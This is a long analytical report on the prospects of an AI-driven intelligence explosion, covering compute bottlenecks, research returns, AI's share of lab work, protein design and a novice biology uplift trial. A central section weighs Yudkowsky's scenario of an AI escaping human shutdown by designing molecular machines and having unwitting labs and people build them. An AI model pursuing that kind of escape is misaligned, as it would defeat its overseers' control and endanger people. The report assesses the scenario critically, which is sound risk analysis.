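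Yudkowsky's guesses also fit this formula. If his computing guess is taken at its maximum of 5, they imply an elasticity of about 0.88 and a weight of about a third on compute. An elasticity below 1 would make compute a bottleneck in the economist's sense, but more thinking alone could still raise output up to about 4,000-fold. He offered the numbers in passing, so they are weak evidence, but they show that someone can accept a compute bottleneck and still expect an enormous speed-up.

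### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, including staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. They then examined how the companies' ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

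Their first version measures raw compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Their second measures how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and gives −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the first estimate is right, AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips. If the second is right, additional researchers would be almost useless without more chips.

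The two versions give different results because they use different prices for an experiment. One uses the price of a fixed amount of computing, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies shifted their spending from staff to compute, which is typical when two inputs are substitutes and one gets cheaper. The other uses the price of an experiment at the size of the largest models, which rose relative to wages because those models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as one would expect if their researchers couldn't do without them.

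Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not be affected, but if it changed over time, both could be distorted. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong, because it effectively treats the number of full-size experiments as constant for a decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. On those figures, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, rather than a third as much, although the definitions may differ.

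The first estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They call the result "qualitatively similar", although 1 is the dividing line in their own theory. They show that below 1, AI researchers can produce an explosion only if a fixed number of human researchers could eventually have produced one too. But with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow output to rise roughly 300-fold. Whether the elasticity is above or below 1 therefore matters more for whether growth could continue without limit than for whether it could be dangerous.

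The dispute comes down to whether small experiments are good guides to large models. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-size run. But if that ratio stays fixed, compute is still a bottleneck, because the experiments have to grow with the models. More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck either, since they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for final training in the same proportion. To remove it, AI researchers would have to become steadily better at predicting how large models behave from small ones. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible, and note that people can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, but they describe the evidence on compute as mixed.

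### Returns to software research

Even with plenty of compute, progress could slow as good ideas get harder to find. Whether it does depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI systems do all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if $r$ is above 1, because the additional researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and slows if $r$ is below 1.

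In the model that Chan and colleagues use, software quality $A$ grows according to $\dot A = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, where $E$ is research effort. The parameter $\lambda$ measures how much adding researchers helps, $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $r=\lambda/\beta$. Under full automation, $E$ rises in proportion to $A$, so the percentage growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If doubling the researchers exactly doubles the pace of discovery, $\lambda$ is 1 and the factor becomes $2^{1/r-1}$. (This $r$ is not the exponent in the earlier growth equation $\dot A=kA^r$, which in the present terms would be $1+\lambda-\beta$, but both mark the start of acceleration at 1.)

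Small differences in $r$ matter more the longer the process runs. In the table, $\lambda$ is 1 and the first doubling takes four and a half months, which is the recent pace according to Chan and colleagues.

| Returns $r$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 9.2 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |
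| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three, the 90 per cent range also includes values well below 1, so the data can't rule out a slowdown. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each area, so they missed anyone who contributed from outside it.

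Growth in compute may also have inflated the estimates. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so part of what looks like better software may depend on bigger computers, which would not be available in a software-only explosion. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the true value could be higher. For example, most estimates leave out the improvements that developers make after a model's main training.

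Using average values, they calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else got in the way. But their average for $\lambda$ is 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of discovery. Both Ord and Whitfill and Wu assume that $\lambda$ can't be above 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The result is still important under more conservative assumptions. With the same $r$ but $\lambda$ set to 1, the tenfold increase takes almost two years. Alternatively, if software efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the first doubling takes about seven and a half months and the tenfold increase takes nearly two and a half years.

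Training time is a harder problem. At ten times the present pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. That pace would require much shorter training runs or large improvements to already trained models, and they say it is unclear how far either can go. Training also helps set the minimum generation time in Ord's argument.

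These models mostly describe having more AI researchers rather than better ones. Ord remarks in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a model of rising efficiency describes a "labour explosion". He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Better researchers matter because of Amdahl's law. If a tenth of the work requires people, a billion AI researchers can speed it up at most tenfold, but an AI able to do half of that tenth would raise the limit to twentyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both effects: efficiency adds AI labour, and capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. It doesn't cover the conditions under which a shortage of compute could prevent an explosion.

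### How much research AI systems do now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. According to Chan and colleagues, the company reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The Decoder's headline put the share above 90 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

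The second figure is a remarkable change in five months, but its effect on speed may still be modest. If that 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. This is only a rough estimate, because AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent, and some of the work might not have been worth doing if people had to do it.

The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide. In a 2025 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that has very little value.

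Researchers' own estimates are higher. Anthropic staff surveyed for the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview said it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic nevertheless estimated that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double its overall rate of progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author doubts this estimate and expects that progress would much more than double if researchers worked 40 times faster. The author thinks a speed-up of about five would be enough to double it.

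Under Amdahl's law, the two positions look closer than they sound. Anthropic's figure implies that researchers' labour accounts for about 51 per cent of the work, and Redwood's implies about 63 per cent. When the share is near one half, a small difference in it greatly changes how much labour must speed up to double the overall pace, because if labour is less than half of the work, no speed-up of labour can do so. METR's tentative estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled fits Redwood's guess better than Anthropic's.

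Todd was more cautious, concluding in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

AI systems already do better than people at some research tasks and much worse at others. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat humans who have between 8 and 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster. The same models do poorly on complex debugging. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. This is evidence of research judgement, although choosing the next step is easier than choosing a project.

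Chan and colleagues describe an AI system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. They add that workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference.

METR measures many different tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes on half of its attempts. This horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024, so Chan and colleagues suggest that by mid-2028 AI could be doing research projects that last several months. The forecast depends heavily on which trend continues. In two years, a horizon of one working day would grow to 256 working days if it doubled every three months, but to about 11 if it doubled every seven.

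A long task horizon also doesn't mean reliable work. A project made of five tasks, each with an even chance of success, would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time unless someone noticed and repaired the failures. Test tasks need a clear measure of success, whereas researchers often spend months working out what to measure. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that success on benchmarks may not make people more productive in practice.

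### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked when faster research would become an explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more people or computing power. They measured AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

Their calculation starts by supposing that a model that scores one point higher makes research 15 per cent more productive. Research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 15 per cent more effort eventually brings 15 per cent more efficiency. They estimate that every 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so a 15 per cent gain adds about one point, and the loop can sustain itself. If a point raises research productivity by less than 15 per cent, each round of the loop produces a smaller gain than the one before.

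For the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high and conclude that the loop of AI improving AI is not yet strong enough.

An AI feedback loop too weak to cause an explosion could still more than double the long-run benefit of other advances, such as new chips. At 9 per cent, each point gained from those advances would eventually add roughly 0.6 of a point, which would add roughly another 0.35, and so on, for a total of a little over two points.

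The shortfall in this calculation is much smaller than Naam's factor of 5 to 10, since going from 9 to 15 per cent requires less than a doubling. Much of the difference could come from the fourfold figure. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be only about 2 to 4 per cent per point, and the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to reach 15 per cent. These workers may use AI less well than Anthropic's engineers do, so the true gain could lie between their estimates and the fourfold figure.

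The 15 per cent threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate by Ho that it rises tenfold. Using Ho's estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which a return of 9 per cent would already exceed. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means that total research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of effort is producing less and the threshold is higher. These numbers alone are too uncertain to show that an explosion has begun or that it is far away.

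Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But they also describe how a self-sustaining loop could produce only a brief burst of progress. If training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one, the other comes to account for almost all the cost as the first becomes nearly free, and progress stalls. Improvements can also reach a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

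Progress might also accelerate only in narrow areas. AI systems could become very good at the tasks that improve AI, which are often easy to check, without getting much better at work with slow or ambiguous results. Software and mathematics would then advance much faster than fields such as biology. Both camps would be partly right, because AI would improve rapidly without a body but much work in the physical world would remain as slow as before. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but add that a narrow system might discover a much more efficient way to learn and so become a broad one.

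Compute also depends on events outside the laboratory. Local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, by a count that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. A company with AI researchers that need bigger experiments can't reason its way past a missing power connection. (How quickly robots could build more chip factories is a separate question.)

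A few companies hold much of the missing evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public data as almost entirely dependent on what the companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much the companies spend running AI for research. They suggest several ways to measure whether labour can replace compute, the best being to give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

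Asking managers what would happen if labour doubled is probably not informative, because the change is too small. With equal weights, doubling labour alone would multiply output by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5, by 1.41 at 1, and by 1.46 at 2, and no manager can guess that precisely. Asking about a hundredfold increase would separate the answers clearly, but managers have never had that much labour. As AI systems take on more of the work, the companies may soon be able to measure the effect by experiment.

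## Designing molecular machines and doing laboratory work

An AI that only improves software stays inside data centres, which people can switch off. To prevent that, it would need some power over the physical world. Yudkowsky's usual example of how it might get that power is molecular machinery, working devices the size of molecules. In his account, the AI does nearly all the work by thinking and pays existing companies to do the rest.

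Yudkowsky described this route in a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, and he has repeated it in much the same form since. A superintelligence calculates how molecules that nobody has made would behave. It orders some of them from laboratories that make molecules to customers' specifications. The first parts form a crude machine that helps to make a better one, and after a few generations the AI has machines that owe little to biology and can copy themselves. The argument has four premises:

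1. Molecular machines much better than those in living cells are physically possible.
2. A superintelligence could design them from existing knowledge, with few experiments or none.
3. Existing services, and people who don't know what they are helping with, could make the first parts.
4. Each generation could build the next before anyone intervened.

Yudkowsky supports the claim about physics by comparing proteins, which largely weak forces hold in shape, with diamond, which strong bonds hold together. He concludes that evolution has probably not found the best machines. He calls the scenario a lower bound because a superintelligence might think of something better, but it is a lower bound only if it would work, and that depends on the details of the chemistry.

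*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) depends less on any one technology. In a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an escaped AI might "invent new kinds of biotechnology (or whatever else it would do)". Because of the words in brackets, the argument doesn't depend on any particular invention working, but it is also harder to test. Barnett and colleagues complain that the book as a whole is hard to test.

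### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

The idea of self-copying molecular machines comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he proposed "assemblers", devices that would build things by placing reactive molecules with atomic precision. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible. Their dispute ended with four letters, which appear in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

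Smalley pictured an assembler as a hand that picks up atoms. He wrote, in a line that the Foresight Institute quotes, that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". His "fat fingers" objection was that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms as well as the one that moves, so the assembler would need a finger for each. Because fingers are made of atoms too, that many would not fit in a space about a nanometre across. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

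Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. An assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to a chosen spot, and the molecule's own bonds would keep its atoms together. Enzymes and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells already do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what they could make. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they can't build anything unstable in water, and biology has never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He concluded that an assembler would either be a kind of living thing, with the same limits, or use chemistry that nobody knows. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and no liquid. Conveyors and tiny arms would bring molecules together, and most unwanted reactions would not happen because the molecules involved would never come into contact. He expected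 a million operations a second, as reliable as the switches in a computer.

Smalley's last letter compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that a robot arm would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since every living cell contains molecular machines that build molecular machines. Smalley also overstated the need for water, because chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. But Smalley's question about which reactions would work was a good one. Drexler answered by citing his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, which rests on calculation.

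Each placement must be very reliable. If a part needs a million placements and one mistake ruins it, an error rate of one in a million leaves about 37 per cent of parts good. At one error in 100,000, only about one part in 22,000 is good. By comparison, chemists would normally be very pleased with a reaction that works 99 per cent of the time. Drexler said that spare components could make up for failures. Spares would help a factory tolerate some bad parts, but would not help much if nearly all of them were bad.

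Each side claimed that the other had conceded. Smalley wrote that Drexler, by failing to supply a working strategy, had implicitly agreed with him. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, reported that Smalley now accepted assemblers with enzyme-like tools. The next year, the magazine The New Atlantis wrote that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That may have been true, but nobody had built an assembler. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates and range of reactions of such systems, and recommended experiments.

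Drexler wrote to Smalley that nanofactories would need "a multistage systems engineering effort". He was arguing for a funded national programme, and his plan involved building several generations of cruder machines first. A superintelligence might get through those stages faster than people, but Drexler's account gives no reason to think it could skip them.

### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky's more recent versions of the scenario end with what he called diamondoid bacteria. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, traced the phrase to Yudkowsky's September 2021 tweet and found no scientific paper that used it. Diamondoid mechanosynthesis, however, is a real research topic, in which a tool presses reactive molecules into place to build diamond-like structures.

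The most serious attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They planned to demonstrate the basic reaction, assemble complex structures with it, run many assemblies in parallel, and build a factory that could make another factory. They expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, every publication on the project's list is theoretical or computational. The papers looked competent, and the project had much less money than its leaders wanted. Its website still describes the nanofactory as "proposed".

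Experimenters have moved single atoms. In 1989, working near absolute zero, two IBM researchers arranged 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. In 2003, a group in Osaka used the tip of a microscope to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. These results support Drexler's claim that mechanical force can drive chemical reactions, but they fall far short of a million placements without a mistake.

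A simulation can't close that gap by itself, because nobody can do the calculation exactly. An exact description has to cover all the electrons jointly. Even if each electron only doubled the count of numbers required, 50 electrons would need $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Most researchers therefore use density functional theory, which works with the electron density at each point. The theory is exact in principle, but one term in its equations is unknown, so researchers have to approximate it.

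Small errors in that term can have large effects. The rate of a reaction falls exponentially with the energy barrier $E$ that the molecules have to cross:

$$\text{rate} \propto e^{-E/kT},$$

where $kT$ is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. Common approximations can easily misjudge a barrier by 0.1 or 0.2 electronvolts. An error of 0.1 changes the predicted rate about 50-fold, and an error of 0.2 changes it more than 2,000-fold. When two reactions compete, an error of that size can reverse the prediction of which one will win.

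Readers of titotal's post discussed a case of this kind. In one simulation, the atoms always ended up in the arrangement that an earlier calculation had found to be higher in energy. One reader thought this very unlikely, and another suggested that the earlier calculation had left out vibrational energy. Both views were reasonable, and a measurement would have been the quickest way to decide between them.

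Better calculations, as well as experiments, can reduce these errors. Methods that need more computing power are much more accurate for small groups of atoms, and one reader thought that an AI no better than a talented PhD student could find a far better approximation if it made enough attempts. An AI might also be able to wait weeks for a supercomputer to finish a calculation. Another reader objected that this could be circular, because the AI might need nanotechnology to get enough computing power to invent nanotechnology. But even a perfect calculation has to start from the right arrangement of atoms, so someone has to determine by measurement what shape the tool's tip has and which stray atoms are on the surface.

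There are other physical obstacles. The forum post *grey goo is unlikely* points out that very small machines can't keep one part much hotter than another, and that a machine built from rare elements would struggle to find enough of them to copy itself.

How much this matters to the case for AI risk depends on why one believed it. Some of titotal's readers compared Yudkowsky to a passenger, Alice, who keeps warning that the ship's boilers will explode. When an expert shows the boilers are sound, Alice says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. One reader thought people should then trust her a little less. Another said her real theory had always been sabotage, and the boilers were only an example.

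Both can be right, depending on what the routes have in common. Suppose a superintelligence has ten possible routes to physical power, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89 per cent, and ruling one out lowers that only to 87 per cent. But if every route assumes that the AI can invent a complicated physical technology with very few experiments, then if one route fails for that reason, the others probably will too. titotal's evidence is mostly about diamond, but the part about errors in calculation applies more widely.

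### Reinventing technology from books and video

Defenders of the scenario reply that people underestimate what an extreme amount of thought could do. One of them imagined 10,000 people with a billion years to think, every book that existed in 1900, a huge amount of video of the world at that time, and enough computing power for $10^{30}$ operations. This commenter thought there was a good chance that the team could design nearly every modern invention to work the first time it was built. The commenter considered aeroplanes pretty easy, but said the designs would have to be much stronger than necessary to allow for the team's mistakes.

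The history of the aeroplane partly supports this. In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, partly because they had trusted a standard figure for air pressure that was about 50 per cent too high. They built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 small wings in it within a few months, and flew in 1903. Other researchers had already measured lower values, so a better reader might have found the mistake from published work. With $10^{30}$ operations the team could also simulate the airflow instead of building the tunnel.

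A nuclear reactor would be much harder. The neutron was unknown in 1900, and the team would need to know how many neutrons a splitting uranium atom releases, as precisely as Fermi's pile required. No book or film from 1900 contains that number, and physicists still get it by measuring. The team could list a chain reaction as a possibility, but it could not be confident that its first reactor would work.

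Adding material as a safety margin also helps less at the molecular scale. An engineer who is unsure about a bridge can make the beams thicker, but adding atoms to a molecule makes it a different molecule, which may react differently.

The team in the thought experiment also does an enormous amount of thinking. By one common estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second. At that rate, the team's own thinking would take about $3 \times 10^{35}$ operations, some 300,000 times its computing budget. The commenter had chosen that budget as a rough guess at how much computing might be available when the first powerful AIs exist. An AI that had to do all its thinking within that budget could do far less thinking than the team, unless it thought far more efficiently. The commenter also agreed that the abilities of such extreme minds are unimportant for most purposes.

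### Protein structure prediction

Both sides can cite AI's best-known success in biology, the prediction of protein structures, as evidence. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that the number of possible shapes is enormous. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions, the chain would have $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them a second would take about $10^{27}$ years, yet real proteins fold in seconds or less.

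Yudkowsky's early scenario had a superintelligence predict these shapes by calculation. Critics doubted that even a superintelligence could do it without absurd amounts of computing power. Then Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a program far short of superintelligence, did it. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) credits it with cracking a half-century-old problem in 2021. Yudkowsky has since remarked, fairly, that people raise the old objection less often. The critics had wrongly concluded that because the problem was so hard to solve by trying everything, nobody could find a cleverer way.

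AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured one at a time and deposited in a public data bank since 1971, rather than working them out from the laws of physics. It also compared related proteins from different species, because parts of a chain that change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes the program's strength to this narrow, specialised data, which took decades to collect.

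An AI doesn't have to collect the protein data again, so most of the slow work for proteins is done. That makes the early, protein-based stages of Yudkowsky's scenario more plausible than they were in 2008. It does little for the later stages, because no comparable data set exists for diamondoid reactions.

Predicting the shape of a natural protein is also easier than designing a new one that does a job. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes a test in which two of the company's models each had 24 or 48 hours to design small proteins that would stick to given targets, with almost no human help. The models used specialist design programs built by other researchers, and two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 worked, or 27 per cent, compared with the usual 10 to 15 per cent. The models succeeded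 on 14 of 15 targets.

Those results support the claim that an AI could have its designs made by existing services, since an AI did so in the test. They give weaker support to the claim that it would need few experiments. If a machine needed ten new parts and each design had a 35 per cent chance of working, the best average rate in the test, the chance that ten untested designs would all work would be about 1 in 36,000. If the AI could order 30 designs for each part and find out which ones worked, it would almost certainly get all ten parts, provided the designs succeeded or failed independently.

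Success rates for single targets ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, and none of the 90 designs for one bacterial protein was confirmed to work. On a different target, the generally weaker model succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why. One round of testing removed the need for much foresight, but the designers could not tell beforehand where testing would be needed most. Binding to a target is also much simpler than building the next machine.

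### A trial with 153 novices

AI systems without hands can also work through people, and an AI's knowledge might make up for those people's lack of skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off.

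Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, which together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed a core series of three tasks.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence: assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core sequence: predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
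| Core sequence: result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Cell culture alone: result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The forecasts were far too high. If 27 per cent of the people using the models had finished, about 21 would have done so rather than four. But the trial is less informative about how much the models helped, because so few people finished in either group. The models could have made success anything from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely, a range that includes the ratio of 2.25 the forecasters had expected.

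Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks after the fact. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People who had the models also got further through almost every task and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The models probably did help, though the effect was fairly small.

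Tacit knowledge may not explain the whole result, but some of the evidence points to it. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show how a technique should look. Model users also became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping.

But cell culture turned out much easier than the planners had expected. They had thought it would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. The models were least useful in a task that required reading DNA sequences and choosing the right materials, where they often gave wrong answers. These errors came from gaps in knowledge, and newer models are likely to make fewer of them. Nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

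The novices also had trouble getting good help from the models. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded a picture, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Trained scientists can tell when an answer is wrong and know what to ask next, so the trial doesn't show how much the same models would speed up an expert. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone working alone would have to do.

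### An enzyme system with disputed credit

In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Researchers also first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's gene editing, as an odd repeated pattern in DNA.

Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, describe how copies of Claude searched 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One copy noticed a row of repeats beside the gene for such an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human intervention, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). Scripps News reports Anthropic's estimate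 that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months.

The virus's genome had been public since 2021, but the researchers who published it identified the enzyme without describing the repeats. In Anthropic's follow-up test, its four most capable models spotted the repeats at least 90 per cent of the time when the DNA was pasted into their instructions. One of them did so only 32 per cent of the time when it had the same DNA in files and a full set of analysis tools, often because it never looked at a long enough stretch.

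Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same thing. His group had worked on it for four years, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of taking the work deliberately. He thought the more plausible explanation was that people had guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic disputes his account.

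Independent discovery is also possible. In the same week, a team that included Stanford researchers posted a report of similar repeats beside another family of enzymes, which they had found with a model trained only on DNA. Outsiders can't determine who deserves credit without records of the model's training data and what its users told it. If Mestre's work reached the model, the case is weaker evidence of AI discovery, though the follow-up test suggests the models can find the pattern on their own.

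Nobody knows yet what the system does, but Yoon and colleagues found that infected bacteria produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats, which suggests that the system has a function. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that the gap between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge "is where most of the work lives". The search took less than a day, and the laboratory work to explain the pattern has barely started.

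### Laboratories that AI directs

The same difference in pace appears elsewhere. AI shortens the thinking and the paperwork a great deal, and the physical steps much less.

| Work | Time with AI | Time without it | Physical step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing proteins that stick to a target | 24–48 hours | Weeks or months | Weeks to make and test them |
| Finding the repeats beside the enzyme | 21.5 hours | Weeks or months | Experiments on its function, unfinished |
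| Analysing a chemical sample | 23 minutes | Report after four days | 2–10 minutes per instrument run |

Design has been cut to a day or two, so testing is now the bottleneck in the protein work. The chemical analysis gained far more because the instruments were already quick. According to the laboratory's records, processing one of the two measurements took only about two minutes of hands-on work. Most of the four days was waiting, since the staff handle samples one at a time and other work comes up.

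Robots can also remove some of the waiting at the bench, though they can produce mistaken results quickly too. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, or more than two a day. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the software had misidentified what was in the samples and that the lab had not made any new materials.

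AI companies are now trying to connect their models to more laboratory equipment. Anthropic launched Claude Science, a set of research tools, in 2026, and says it is investing in ways for AI agents to operate physical devices safely. For now, though, R&D World reports that its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told researchers not to let Claude run "open-loop", without a person checking. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

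Better robots would not speed up the biology itself. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide. If each round of making and testing takes three weeks, only 17 rounds fit into a year, so an AI would save more time by needing fewer rounds than by planning each one faster.

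## Driverless cars and Brooks's dated predictions

A laboratory can make and test a new protein within weeks, but it took about 33 years to get from a van that drove itself along an empty motorway to a taxi that the public could hire with nobody at the wheel. Sceptics often cite this history when someone treats an impressive demonstration as a nearly finished product. Rodney Brooks has gone further than most by publishing dated forecasts and grading them every January.

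### From an empty motorway to paid rides

In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a van that drove itself at about 96 kilometres an hour near Munich. Brooks recalls in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that he attended a talk about it that year. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself 98 per cent of the way while a person worked the pedals.

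DARPA, the US defence research agency, then organised races. The best vehicle in the 2004 race, held in the Mojave Desert, covered about 7 of the 142 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six finished the Urban Challenge, which added junctions and other traffic on a closed air base. Google started its own project in 2009, and in 2012 Brooks rode in one of its cars on a California freeway and returned safely.

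Many executives thought the rest would be quick. Ford said in 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels carrying paying passengers by 2021. Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 such predictions, 18 of which were due by the end of 2025. Brooks judged that none had come true.

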